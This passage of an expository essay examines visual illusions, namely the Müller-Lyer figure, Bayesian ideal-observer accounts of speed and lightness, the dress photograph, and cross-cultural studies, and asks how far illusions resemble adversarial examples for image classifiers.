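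Variants of the figure make the depth account hard to accept as a complete explanation. The illusion survives when dots or faces replace the fins, and Illusions Index's *Müller-Lyer Illusion* describes a version with circles at the ends of the lines. None of these looks much like the corner of a room. Some results are also hard to explain by simple averaging. Briscoe cites experiments in which the line looked too short when the spreading fins were moved outwards, away from it. Averaging predicts that the line should have looked too long, because the distance between the tips had increased.

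Researchers have not agreed on an explanation for the illusion. Amir and Firestone report that researchers increasingly think several mechanisms produce it together, because so many theories have partly succeeded. Different versions of the figure may even depend on different mechanisms. If so, a result from one version would not settle the cause of another.

### Which mechanisms most resemble adversarial attacks

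Of these illusions, the rotating snakes are the best candidate for an adversarial example. The checker shadow percept can be defended as correct about the depicted scene, but the perceived rotation can't, because the picture doesn't depict a turning wheel. The illusion comes from many weak effects acting in the same direction, ordinary images rarely produce it, and Kitaoka found the strongest versions by repeated testing on human vision. The Hermann grid is another good candidate because nothing in the picture corresponds to the grey smudges people see.

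However, neither figure is a small perturbation. The snakes use the full range from black to white, and Backus and Oruç note that the motion weakens rapidly as contrast falls, so a faint snake pattern laid over a photograph probably wouldn't make the photograph seem to turn. The motion aftereffect also differs from adversarial examples because it comes from a change in the visual system rather than in the rocks. The analogy works only if we count the waterfall and the rocks as one long input.

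Illusions that come from useful rules about depth or lighting are the worst candidates for natural adversarial examples. In Gregory's account of the Müller-Lyer figure, the scaling that causes the illusion also keeps a person looking the same height as they walk away, so a visual system without it would be much worse at judging size. If Gregory is right, the figure belongs in this group. If averaging or blurring is the cause, it is closer to the Rotating Snakes, because the error comes from coarse measurement and what we see would not be correct for any scene.

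The main objection to this ranking is that a circuit quirk may itself be part of an efficient code. Laparra and Malo calculated how sensors should respond to carry the most information about natural scenes, or to make the smallest errors. The best sensors changed with their surroundings in ways that produce aftereffects, so they conclude that these illusions are not arbitrary failures. Backus and Oruç similarly argue that the adaptation behind the snakes illusion increases sensitivity and saves energy, and that it normally does little harm if motion detectors don't correct for its side effects.

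A system can be efficient on ordinary images and still have weaknesses that unusual ones expose. Image classifiers have such weaknesses even though they perform well on the kind of photographs they were trained for. Efficiency therefore matters less here than whether vision could lose the illusion without getting worse. Backus and Oruç point out that an ideal observer who knew how nerve activity changes during a steady view could tell that the snakes in the Rotating Snakes illusion were still. Some people with good vision see no motion in such patterns, which suggests that good vision does not require this illusion.

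## Illusions as best guesses from prior assumptions

Whether removing an illusion would make vision worse depends partly on how much the light reaching the eye reveals about the scene. When several scenes could produce the same light, any percept is a guess, and even the best guessing strategy is sometimes wrong. Researchers study this with ideal observers, mathematical models that make the best possible estimate given the noise, priors and penalties for error. If an ideal observer makes the same error as people, removing the illusion would mean larger errors on average.

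### Bayes' rule and the checker shadow

Helmholtz's idea that perception is a best guess needs a rule for guessing. Geisler and Kersten (2002), in *Illusions, perception and Bayes*, illustrate the problem with a circle. A slanted circle can produce exactly the same image on the retina as an ellipse facing the viewer, so the image alone can't settle which one is there. Bayes' rule combines the image with what the observer already knows:

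P(scene | image) = P(image | scene) × P(scene) / P(image)

P(scene) is the prior, the probability of a state of the world before the current evidence. P(image | scene) is the likelihood, the probability of the image if that scene were real. Bayes' rule combines these into the posterior, the probability of the scene given the image. Suppose slanted circles are nine times as common as ellipses of the matching shape, and both are equally likely to produce the image. The posterior odds are then also nine to one, so an observer who wants to be right as often as possible should see a circle. If one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other, the best choice may be different.

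The checker shadow has the same kind of ambiguity. The light that a surface sends to the eye equals the light falling on it multiplied by the share it reflects. If square A reflects 30% of 100 units of light, and square B, in the shadow, reflects 60% of 50 units, both send 30 units to the eye. Those 30 units fit a dark tile in bright light and a light tile in dim light equally well. The rest of the picture favours a light tile in dim light for B, because a cylinder casts a shadow over B and the board's alternating pattern puts a light tile there. If these clues make "light tile in shadow" 95% probable before the observer considers B's own grey, it stays 95% probable afterwards, because both interpretations predict the same grey.

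B therefore looks lighter than A. This is lightness constancy, the tendency to see a surface's lightness as stable when the light coming from it changes. Without it, a white shirt would seem to turn grey whenever its wearer stepped into the shade. Viewers can also assume different lighting from one another, as they may have done with a famous photograph of a dress.

Geisler and Kersten cite an experiment by Bloj, Kersten and Hurlbert that is hard to explain with the simpler theory that vision just compares each patch with its neighbours. People looked at a figure they could see as either of two three-dimensional shapes. Its surface colour seemed to depend on which shape they saw, although the retinal image stayed the same. The researchers had predicted this from an ideal observer that accounted for how nearby surfaces reflect light onto each other.

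### The slow-speed model

Low-contrast patterns, such as pale grey stripes on a slightly paler background, usually look slower than high-contrast patterns moving at the same speed, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) derives this illusion from the assumptions that the eye's measurements are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion.

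For motion along a single line, the prior for speed v is a bell curve centred on zero, with variance σₚ². The measurement m equals the true speed plus random noise with variance σ². Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior:

P(v | m) ∝ exp(−v² / 2σₚ²) × exp(−(m − v)² / 2σ²)

The most probable speed is where this curve peaks. Setting the slope of its logarithm to zero gives v/σₚ² = (m − v)/σ², and solving for v gives the estimate:

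estimate = m × σₚ² / (σₚ² + σ²)

The fraction is less than 1, so the estimate is always slower than the measurement. Suppose a pattern moves at a speed of 10, the prior has a standard deviation of 4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at high contrast and 3 at low contrast. The average estimate is then 10 × 16/(16 + 1) = 9.4 at high contrast and 10 × 16/(16 + 9) = 6.4 at low contrast.

Low contrast increases the noise because the model estimates speed from changes in brightness, and the same error in measuring brightness causes a larger error in speed when the stripes differ only slightly. In this one-dimensional version, cutting the contrast to a third triples the standard deviation of the noise, as in the example.

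The model also explains a stranger illusion. When the outline of a thin, tilted rhombus moves straight to the right, people see it move right at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast. A fat rhombus seems to move almost straight to the right at both contrasts.

When a long straight edge moves, a viewer can see only the part of its motion at right angles to the edge, because sliding along its own length changes nothing visible. The visible motion of each edge is therefore consistent with many velocities, which form a line on a graph of horizontal against vertical speed. Edges with different slopes give different lines, which cross at the rhombus's true velocity.

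Noise blurs these lines into bands. For a fat rhombus, the bands cross at a wide angle and overlap only near the true velocity. For a thin rhombus, the bands are nearly parallel, so at low contrast they overlap along a long strip that includes slower, diagonal velocities. The prior favours the slow end of the strip.

Their equation shows how large the difference can be. For a rhombus tilted at 45 degrees, with edges that differ in direction by only 10 degrees, the estimated direction is about 2 degrees from the true one when the noise variance is 0.1% of the prior variance. At a tenth of the contrast, the error grows to 37 degrees. If the edges differ by 80 degrees instead, which makes the rhombus nearly square, the error at the lower contrast is only about 1 degree.

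Weiss and colleagues showed three people low-contrast rhombuses that ranged from thin to fat. The direction of motion they saw changed gradually with the shape, as the model predicted. The model has one adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior, and no value of it would make the model predict that people see thin rhombuses more accurately than fat ones. Earlier explanations had to assume that vision switches between rules depending on contrast and shape.

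### Priors measured in real scenes

Weiss and colleagues admitted that they had "no direct evidence" that their prior was correct. For some other illusions, researchers have measured the relevant properties of real scenes.

Howe and Purves (2005), in *The Müller-Lyer illusion explained by the statistics of image-source relationships*, did this for the Müller-Lyer figure. According to Amir and Firestone, the study used a laser scanner to record the distance to whatever appeared at each pixel in pictures of grass, trees and gentle slopes. Howe and Purves laid templates shaped like the two Müller-Lyer lines over the pictures and, wherever a template matched, looked up the real size of whatever produced the match. Matches for the line with spreading fins were more likely to come from physically longer things. An observer who used these statistics to guess real lengths would therefore see the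 illusion. Scenes that included buildings had the same bias, but it was no stronger.

This supports the idea that an illusion can occur when a cue appears without the property it usually accompanies, but it doesn't prove that the statistics cause the illusion, and Amir and Firestone don't commit to that explanation. Sakiyama and Gunji (2013), in *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in Ant Foraging*, object that a blind man who had never experienced these visual statistics also had the illusion. People might inherit the prior through evolution instead of learning it. But the illusion also occurs by touch, and someone tracing a line with a finger doesn't have to allow for an unknown distance.

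Kemp, Xu and Cropper (2026), in *A Bayesian Account of the Phantom Lighthouse Illusion*, used laser scans to explain a much larger error. At night, a person standing with their back to a lighthouse may see the beams sweeping overhead as coming from a second lighthouse far in front of them. Visitors to Lady Elliot Island in Australia routinely ask staff about these non-existent lighthouses.

In the model, a beam over a dark sea gives no information about distance, so the prior alone determines how far away each part looks. Scans of 76 outdoor scenes supplied the prior. On average, the nearest surface was farthest away at eye level and closer at higher angles. The scanner measured distances only up to 120 metres, so an observer with this prior greatly underestimates the distance to the end of the beam. If a point seems closer than it is, it also seems to move more slowly, because it appears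 to cover less ground. When the far end of the beam seems slower than the near end, the observer takes the far end to be the source.

For a lighthouse 30 metres tall, the model predicts that the illusion begins when the observer is about 67 metres in front of it. A rival explanation is that people mistake the way the beams converge in the image for real convergence. Its simplest version predicts the illusion at any distance above zero.

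Kemp and colleagues tested 30 people in virtual reality. In one task, the program varied the distance and people said whether the beam came from in front or behind. The illusion began at a median distance of 75 metres, with a 95% credible interval of 51 to 95 metres for the average. When people adjusted the distance themselves, the median was 112.5 metres.

These results favour the Bayesian model over the simplest version of its rival, but the close match to 67 metres is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers got the scans only after collecting their data. Before the experiment, they had used a prior from artificial scenes to predict a range of 50 to 100 metres. Other reasonable choices about the likelihood or the estimate change the prediction to 120 or 54 metres.

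The model also predicts that a horizontal beam should seem to slope down towards the ground, and people did have to tilt the beam up by about 10 degrees before it looked level. It further predicts that a beam running past the observer should seem to bend towards them. The two measuring methods gave opposite results, so the experiment did not support this prediction.

### The argument that illusions are optimal

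Weiss and colleagues conclude that many motion illusions come from a strategy that is optimal under reasonable assumptions. This argument has three premises:

1. The observer's prior matches the environment.
2. The noise in the observer's measurements is as the model assumes.
3. The observer combines the prior and the measurements optimally.

If all three are true, no other way of using the same information would do better on average, so the illusion is not a defect.

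The evidence that the speed prior matches the environment is indirect. In *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, Stocker and Simoncelli (2006) had five people judge which of two patterns was faster. They estimated each person's noise from how much the answers varied, and the prior from the remaining bias. Everyone's prior fell as speed rose, but it gave more probability to high speeds than a bell curve does. Models with a bell-curve prior and noise that didn't depend on speed fitted much worse, in some cases not much better than random guessing.

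The simple formula therefore explains why low contrast makes motion look slower, but its numbers are not reliable. The experiment also shows only which prior would account for people's behavior, not the true distribution of speeds on the retina, which is hard to measure because eye, head and body movements all affect it.

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that researchers often choose priors and likelihoods to fit results they already have. They also doubt that one speed prior could be optimal for everything, since an oncoming car and a leaf in the wind move at different speeds. Weiss and colleagues had added a function that converts a pattern's contrast into perceived contrast, and Bowers and Davis object that its only justification was a better numerical fit. This is not entirely fair, because Weiss and colleagues cite a study by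 Hürlimann, Kiper and Carandini that measured such a function for each person in a separate task and found general agreement with the model.

Fast patterns are harder for the Bayesian model to explain. Bowers and Davis cite experiments in which low contrast made them look faster instead of slower. Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014), in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, tested six people and found no significant reversal of this kind, but they did find a pattern that the model could not reproduce. The effect of contrast shrank as speed rose when both stimuli had low contrast (3% and 15%), but grew when the contrasts were 15% and 95%. With a single prior, the model predicts that both trends go in the same direction. Adding an earlier stage in which contrast distorts the speed signal improved the fit, but only at low speeds.

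Stocker and Simoncelli acknowledge that if low contrast made fast patterns look faster, a prior that rises at high speeds could fit that too. Bowers and Davis regard this flexibility as the central problem, because researchers who can change the prior after seeing the data can describe almost any behaviour as optimal. Their criticism applies less to the rhombus, since no setting of the model predicts the opposite result. It also applies less to the Müller-Lyer and lighthouse studies, whose priors came from measured scenes.

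Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that Bowers and Davis misdescribe the purpose of Bayesian models and don't compare the models with specific alternatives. They emphasize that an optimal solution can explain behaviour by showing what purpose the behaviour serves. In a rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) say that, in practice, researchers also treat a successful model as evidence that people are optimal.

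Even if the prior and noise are right, people might not combine them optimally. Bowers and Davis cite a 2008 study on the "remarkable inefficiency" of human motion perception. They also point out that simple rules of thumb could give much the same answers as Bayes' rule, so a good fit doesn't show which one the brain uses.

Some percepts contradict each other. *Perception of Perspective Angles* describes people who looked along a straight railway line and estimated that they could see many hundreds of metres of rail. But the angle they saw between the rails would have been right only if the rails met less than six metres away. No real scene has both properties, so any sensible prior gives the combination a probability of zero, and an ideal observer could never choose it. A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that vision estimates angle and distance separately. Each estimate might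 then be a good guess, but the two together would not be the best guess about a single scene.

### The size–weight illusion

When people lift two boxes of equal weight but different sizes, the smaller one feels heavier. A simple Bayesian account predicts the opposite, because larger things usually weigh more and that expectation should pull the estimate toward it. Suppose both boxes weigh 400 grams, but a person expects 600 grams from the large one and 200 from the small one. If expectation contributes a quarter of the estimate, the large box should feel like 450 grams and the small one like 350.

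Bays (2024), in *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics*, explains the reversal with efficient coding, the principle that the nervous system should measure common values more precisely than rare ones. For the large box, weights near 600 grams are common and much lighter weights are rare, so precision falls as weight falls. The sensation of lifting 400 grams is therefore consistent with a wide range of lighter weights but only a narrow range of heavier ones, and averaging over these possibilities gives an estimate below 400 grams. For the small box, precision falls as weight rises, so the estimate is above 400 grams. The prior still pulls each estimate towards the expected weight, but in this model the uneven precision has a larger effect.

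Bays fitted the model to an experiment in which 30 people lifted pairs of cubes that weighed the same but differed in size. On average, the smaller cube felt heavier in every pair. The model reproduced this effect and finer details, such as a stronger illusion for heavier cubes.

Bayesian models can therefore explain errors in either direction, towards what people expect or away from it, which is the kind of flexibility that worries Bowers and Davis. But Bays's model is more constrained because it ties the size of the bias to how much people's answers vary, and the data broadly fitted this relationship. Its weak point is the fitted prior, which was about nine times as wide as the actual spread of weights among everyday objects of a given size. Bays suggests that people may have only weak expectations about unfamiliar objects, or that the sample of objects was unrepresentative. In either case,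 the fit doesn't confirm that the prior matches the environment.

### Optimal on average and wrong at one input

Even if all three premises hold, an observer can be optimal on average and still be badly wrong about a particular input. The low-contrast example, with a prior standard deviation of 4 and a noise standard deviation of 3, illustrates this. The table compares the errors of the Bayesian estimate and the raw measurement, where error is the average squared difference from the true speed.

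| True speed | Error of the raw measurement | Error of the Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3.7 |
| 6.4 | 9 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 9 | 16.6 |
| Average over the prior | 9 | 5.8 |

At a speed of 10, the Bayesian estimate is too slow by 3.6 on average, which adds 13.0 to the mean squared error, and the remaining noise adds 3.7. The estimate is worse than the raw measurement whenever the speed exceeds 6.4. If the prior is right, speeds that high occur only about 11% of the time, and the smaller errors at low speeds outweigh the larger errors at high speeds.

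Someone who knew the observer's prior could exploit it by always showing fast, low-contrast patterns. An input can therefore be adversarial even for a strategy that is optimal on average. But an attacker who chooses the inputs also changes how common each speed is, so the prior no longer matches what the observer sees, and the strategy is not optimal while the attack lasts. Similarly, Kemp and colleagues expect illusions when a near-optimal visual system is shown stimuli that differ from natural scenes.

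Illusions still differ in an important way from the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers. In the speed example, removing the bias would raise the average error from 5.8 to 9. By contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training did not make their network worse at classifying ordinary digits, so at least some of its vulnerability to adversarial examples was not necessary for good average performance.

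The Bayesian defence is also less convincing when the viewer has plenty of information. The lines in a Müller-Lyer figure are sharp, and people can look at them for as long as they like, so noise alone shouldn't give a prior much influence. Howe and Purves rely instead on uncertainty about whether a line in an image comes from a short object nearby or a long one far away. This uncertainty matters for a line in a landscape, but not for the length of a line on a sheet of paper. An ideal observer that knew the paper was flat and had to report the lengths on it would judge the two lines equal.

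## The dress photograph and assumed lighting

In the checker shadow, the cylinder and the pattern of the board give viewers much the same idea of the lighting. A photograph of a dress became famous in February 2015 because its surroundings leave viewers with different ideas of the lighting. Cecilia Bleasdale took it on her phone in an English shop, at half past three on a winter afternoon. The dress, which she planned to wear to her daughter's wedding, was blue with black lace, but her daughter saw it in the photograph as white with gold lace. Friends disagreed too, and after one of them posted the picture on Tumblr, people wrote 4.4 million tweets about it within 24 hours.

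Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015), in *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by ‘the dress’ photograph*, call the image's pixels blue and brown, which matches neither description. Most people use these names when they see the colours alone on a neutral background.

### How the same pixel can be white or blue

Colour constancy is like lightness constancy, but for changes in the colour of the light. A sheet of paper sends bluish light to the eye in outdoor shade and yellowish light under an old-fashioned bulb, but looks white in both. At each wavelength, the light reaching the eye equals the light falling on the surface multiplied by the share the surface reflects. To recover that share, vision has to divide by an estimate of the light falling on the surface, so a different estimate gives a different colour.

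Suppose we divide light into a yellowish part and a bluish part. The eye has three types of colour receptor, but two parts are enough here. The body of the dress sends the eye 40 units of yellowish light and 60 of bluish light, and the lace sends 30 and 15. The table shows what share of each part the cloth must reflect if the dress is in dim blue shade, and if it is in bright yellow light.

| | Light reaching the eye (yellowish, bluish) | In blue shade of 50 and 75 units | In yellow light of 300 and 150 units |
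|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 40, 60 | 80%, 80%: white | 13%, 40%: blue |
| Lace | 30, 15 | 60%, 20%: gold | 10%, 10%: black |

One assumption about the light therefore changes both colours together. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found the same link when people matched parts of the dress with a colour picker. The colour a person chose for a brown region predicted their choice for the blue region next to it, with a correlation of 0.59.

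The photograph of the dress is unusually ambiguous. Witzel, Racey and O’Regan (2017) point out in *The most reasonable explanation of “the dress”* that daylight varies from blue to reddish yellow, and that the colours of the dress vary in almost the same way. So the colour differences could come from the light or from the cloth. The background seems to be in yellow light, but the dress could be in that light too or in shade in front of it.

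Witzel and colleagues also describe a test from *The many colours of 'the dress'* (Gegenfurtner, Bloj and Toscani, 2015). Shifting the picture's colours away from the daylight range made people agree about what they saw, and in one version they all called the body of the dress pink. The arrangement of the picture also matters. *#TheDress* (Hesslinger and Carbon, 2016) tested 24 people who saw white and gold and 24 who saw blue and black. Scrambling the image, which removed information about the lighting, reduced the difference between the groups.

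### How many people saw each version

Lafer-Sousa and colleagues asked 1,401 people to describe the dress in their own words. Blue and black was the most common answer (57%), followed by white and gold (30%) and blue and brown (11%). The 313 people who had never seen the picture before gave similar answers, so the publicity had not created the disagreement. Differences between screens can't fully explain it, because 53 people who saw the picture on the same calibrated display in a laboratory also disagreed.

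Wallisch (2017), in *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation*, found the opposite majority in two online surveys. In 2015, 59% of 8,084 people reported white and gold and 27% reported blue and black. In 2016, 56% of 5,333 people reported white and gold and 31% reported blue and black. One possible reason is that Wallisch asked what people saw the first time, and those who later switched mostly went from white and gold to blue and black. But this can't be the whole explanation, because first-time viewers in the study by Lafer-Sousa and colleagues mostly saw blue and black. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues also showed the picture at about a third of its original size, and found that larger versions produced more white-and-gold answers.

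It's also unclear whether people fall into separate groups in how they see the dress. Gegenfurtner and colleagues found a continuous range of colour matches, and the matches of people who saw white and gold differed from those of people who saw blue and black mainly in lightness. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found three clusters. The way researchers ask people what they see seems to matter. Scientific American's *How "The Dress" Became an Illusion Unlike Any Other* describes an experiment by Bosco Tjan and colleagues in which students' colour matches were spread along a continuum, but the students mostly used one of two pairs of colour names.

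### Tests of the lighting explanation

Witzel and colleagues asked 31 people to adjust a disc on a screen until it matched each part of the dress, and later until it matched the light they thought was falling on the dress. People who assumed bluer light tended to see a yellower dress. The correlation was −0.39, so assumed lighting explained about 15% of the variation in perceived colour. After removing statistical outliers, the researchers found a correlation of −0.72, which raised the share explained to about 52%. They consider the second figure more realistic because some people may have matched the background light by mistake. That is plausible, but the large gap between the figures makes the size of the effect uncertain.

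The correlation also doesn't show that assumptions about the light determine the colours people see, because a person who already sees a white dress could work out that the light must be blue. To test whether such assumptions can change the colours, Witzel and colleagues showed 20 people the same dress on a woman standing either in shade or in sunlight, and then showed everyone the original photograph. Those who had seen the shaded version were more likely to see white and gold, and the correlation between the version shown and the colours seen was 0.52.

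Simple contrast with the surroundings can't explain this result, because the area around the dress was lighter in the shaded picture, which should have made the dress look darker. But the two groups had only 9 and 11 people, and the researchers acknowledge that one group might have included more people who already saw white and gold.

Some of the evidence about the lighting people assume is conflicting. *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress* (Toscani, Gegenfurtner and Doerschner, 2017) found that the two groups assumed different colours of light in the picture's foreground, as the explanation requires. However, the groups did not differ in how bright they thought the light was or where they thought it came from. If people see the dress as lighter because they assume dimmer light, as in the worked example, the groups' brightness estimates should also have differed. On direction,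 *Dressing Up for a BBQ on a Blurry Street* (Martinovic, 2019) found that people who saw white and gold were more likely to report light from behind than from the side. Many people in that study also misidentified what else was in the photograph.

### Early risers and night owls

If experience shapes assumptions about light, people who spend more time in daylight should expect bluer light and see the dress as white and gold more often, while people who stay up late under yellowish bulbs should more often see it as blue and black. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues suggested this in 2015, and Wallisch tested it by asking people whether they were early risers or night owls.

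Larks were more likely than owls to see white and gold, and the difference was greater for people who described themselves as strong larks or strong owls. The finding replicated in the second survey, where the effect was stronger. Wallisch suggests this was because fewer people were answering carelessly by then. However, both surveys recruited people through social media and popular articles about the dress, and asked them to remember what they had first seen.

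The proposed link through lighting is weak. In the second survey, about 3,300 people said whether they thought the light was natural or artificial. Owls were more likely than larks to choose artificial light, but being a lark or an owl explained only about 0.7% of the variation in answers (based on the reported chi-squared value of 22.43). Sleeping habits may therefore be a clue to how people form assumptions, but they barely help predict what lighting a particular person will assume.

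The results for age also fit this explanation poorly. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues expected older people to see white and gold more often because older people tend to rise early. In Wallisch's data, the share who saw white and gold rose from about 50% in late adolescence to just over 60% in middle age, but fell to about 30% by age 75. Wallisch mentions several possible causes, including yellowing of the eye's lens, and says the data can't distinguish between them.

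### The crocs and socks

An explanation based on one accidental photograph might fit only that photograph, so Wallisch and Karlovich (2019), in *Disagreeing about Crocs and socks*, tried to create a similar disagreement on purpose. They put pink Crocs, a brand of rubber clog, on a black background and lit them with green light. Pink rubber reflects relatively little green light, so with the right lighting, the light that reached the camera from the shoes was roughly grey. They removed any remaining tint with slight digital editing.

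The wearer's white socks took on the colour of the light. Someone who assumes the socks are white can infer that the light is green and see the shoes as pink. Someone who thinks the socks really are green has no reason to correct for the light, and so sees the shoes as grey or green.

The researchers analysed answers from 5,762 people. Under ordinary light, about 98% agreed on the colour of the shoes. Under the coloured light, people disagreed about all five test images, some of which showed mint-green shoes under pinkish light. For the image with the most evenly divided answers, green was the most common answer at 40%, and each of the four main colours got more than 10%. People who saw the socks as white were over 12 times as likely to see the shoes as pink.

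That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who corrects for green light will see both white socks and pink shoes. People who wore white tube socks were also more likely to see pink shoes, which is better evidence for the role of experience, although the effect was small. The strongest support for the theory is that the researchers could use it to produce the disagreement.

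The croc results don't fully explain the dress, however. How people saw the most divisive croc image strongly predicted how they saw an ambiguous photograph of a sneaker. Almost 90% of those who saw pink crocs also saw a pink sneaker, compared with just over 10% of those who saw green crocs. But how people saw the crocs had little or no relation to how they saw the dress. Wallisch and Karlovich conclude that assumptions about fabric matter most for the shoes and assumptions about lighting matter most for the dress. This suggests that people differ in more than how strongly they correct for coloured light in general.

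*Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs* (2022) used a model of coloured erasers under uncertain light to automatically generate new images like the dress photograph.

### What assumed lighting leaves unexplained

Wallisch found that the share of people who saw white and gold differed by about 20 percentage points in the first survey, and 40 in the second, depending on whether they thought the dress was in shadow. If this belief completely determined the colours people saw, the difference would be close to 100 points. Some of the shortfall may come from the question itself, since people are poor at describing the light their visual system has assumed.

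It is also hard to explain why people assume different lighting. One theory is that some people have a stable bias towards seeing bluish colours as grey. Witzel and colleagues tested this by having people adjust a plain disc until it looked grey, and their settings had almost no correlation with the colours they saw in the dress (−0.02). With only 31 people, though, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. Wallisch cites a twin study that attributed about a third of the variation to genes, and another that found a modest link with the density of yellow pigment in the eye.

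Witzel and colleagues suggest that people keep their first interpretation because the photograph looks like an ordinary picture of a real scene. Only about 1% of people in Wallisch's surveys said the colours kept switching, whereas the Necker cube flips for most viewers. Slower changes are more common. In Lafer-Sousa and colleagues' study, 45% of people who had seen the picture before said their perception had changed at some point. In a laboratory retest after three to five days, 3 of 28 people gave a different answer. In *Two Years Later, We Finally Know Why People Saw “The Dress” Differently* (Slate, 2017), Wallisch describes seeing white and gold for four days, then blue and black ever since.

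Where people look could also affect their first impression. In *#TheDress*, Lafer-Sousa and Conway (2017) found that people who saw blue and black focused on a blue region, while those who saw white and gold focused on a golden one. People tended to see the part they weren't attending to as colourless. It isn't clear whether attention caused the difference or followed from it.

### The dress as a natural adversarial example

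The dress photograph resembles the unmodified photographs that machine-learning researchers call natural adversarial examples. If the correct answer is the colour of the real dress, people who see white and gold are confidently wrong about an ordinary picture. Nobody designed the photograph to mislead them, although social media may have helped select it by spreading it from among the millions of pictures that people share.

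The dress divides observers, whereas the Müller-Lyer figure pushes almost everyone's judgement in the same direction. In this respect the dress is more like the perturbations that fooled one of Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifiers but rarely fooled another. *Discontinuous Prior-Mode Sections and the Geometry of Ambiguity in Intrinsic Image Decomposition* (2026) treats this division mathematically, placing the dress at a boundary where two interpretations, a more reflective dress in dim light and a less reflective one in bright light, are equally probable. Near such a boundary, a slight difference in priors can produce a completely different answer. If both interpretations fit the image equally well, an observer who gives blue shade a 55% prior probability should see white and gold, while one who gives it 45% should see blue and black.

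The same paper reports that CLIP, an AI model that relates images to text, is also unusually sensitive to the dress's colours. As the researchers changed the picture's colour temperature, the model's internal representation changed direction most sharply near the standard value for daylight. A photograph of another dress produced several smaller changes in direction. The result shows that CLIP's response to the original dress changes abruptly near that daylight value, but not that CLIP has two interpretations of the dress.

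The dress also differs from the altered panda because it is near a boundary, whereas people don't find the panda ambiguous at all. People who see white and gold are wrong about the actual dress, but a well-designed visual system could make the same mistake with the same picture. Without colour constancy, they would see the pixels' blue and brown, which would still be wrong about the dress.

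## Differences in illusion strength across cultures and individuals

People who grew up in similar surroundings disagree about the dress, perhaps because they have learned to expect different lighting. If other illusions also depend on learning, people from very different surroundings should be less susceptible to them, or susceptible to different figures. If illusions instead come from how human vision develops in any surroundings, they should affect people everywhere similarly. Researchers have tested this for more than a century, mostly with the Müller-Lyer figure, and still disagree.

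### The carpentered-world hypothesis

The British anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers tested the Müller-Lyer illusion on Murray Island, in the Torres Strait, and published the results in 1901. Islanders adjusted a sliding panel until the two lines looked equal. They all saw the illusion, but Rivers called it "distinctly less marked" than in English adults and suspected that the islanders approached the task differently. In 1905, he reported results from southern India, where he had used a better instrument. The illusion was weaker among the Todas, who were herders, than among the English, but it was strongest of all among the Uralis and Sholagas, who lived in the jungle.

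Segall, Campbell and Herskovits (1966) ran a much larger study, with nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups. Each person looked at 12 drawings of the Müller-Lyer figure and said which line was longer. The difference in length varied from drawing to drawing. The score was the number of answers that agreed with the illusion. Americans in Evanston, Illinois, scored high, while the San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, seemed hardly to experience the illusion.

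The researchers explained the difference with the carpentered-world hypothesis, which holds that people who grow up among rectangular rooms and furniture learn to treat slanting lines as right-angled corners in depth. According to Gregory's theory, this habit makes the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal. Someone who grew up with few such corners would not have learned it.

In 2010, Henrich and colleagues made this study their leading example of psychology's reliance on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. They described the illusion as a "culturally evolved by-product". Amir and Firestone argue that this is almost certainly false. They mainly dispute the claim that culture creates the illusion, rather than the weaker claim that culture somewhat changes its strength.

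### Guppies, fingertips and newly sighted children

Animals provide some of the evidence. Santacà and Agrillo trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the fish then saw a Müller-Lyer figure with two equal lines, they tended to choose the line with fins spreading outward from its ends. Researchers have also reported the illusion in pigeons, parakeets, horses, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons.

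*Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, discussed below, points out that cages and aquaria are also full of right angles. But the guppies' tank had transparent walls and contained only gravel and plants, so the fish could have seen only inside corners, like those of a room. They still made the expected choice when one line had folded-back fins, which resemble the outside corner of a box, and the other had no fins.

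The animal evidence is mixed. British pet dogs, which live in carpentered homes, did not show the illusion. In Santacà's study of fish and doves, described in Scimex's *Can animals be tricked by optical illusions?*, a visual illusion consistently fooled some doves but seemed not to affect others.

The versions made of dots, curves or faces are also evidence against the carpentry explanation, as is Howe and Purves's finding that natural landscapes contain the relevant statistics. The Ponzo illusion doesn't need converging lines either. Leibowitz and colleagues produced it with objects in an open field, and Fineman and Carlson with a suitable gradient of dots.

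The Müller-Lyer illusion is about as strong by touch as by sight. People with a larger illusion in one sense also tend to have a larger one in the other, which suggests a shared cause. A finger tracing the corner of a room doesn't feel the arrowhead shape that the corner projects onto the retina. Heller and colleagues found that the touch illusion was at least as strong in people blind from birth as in blindfolded sighted people.

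Gandhi and colleagues (2015) tested nine children in northern India, aged 8 to 16, who were born with dense cataracts in both eyes. Surgeons replaced the lens of one eye, and the children wore a patch over it for 48 hours. Soon after the patch came off, they looked at several versions of the Müller-Lyer figure. Every child chose the line with spreading fins as the longer one in every version. If each child had guessed once, the chance of all nine choosing that line would have been 1 in 512.

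Henrich and colleagues later objected that the sample was tiny, the measure was crude, and the children might have had sight earlier in life. Amir and Firestone reply that nine children are enough when all nine give the same result. They add that the parents noticed the blindness within months of birth. Some of the children could probably tell light from dark, but that would not have taught them how corners look.

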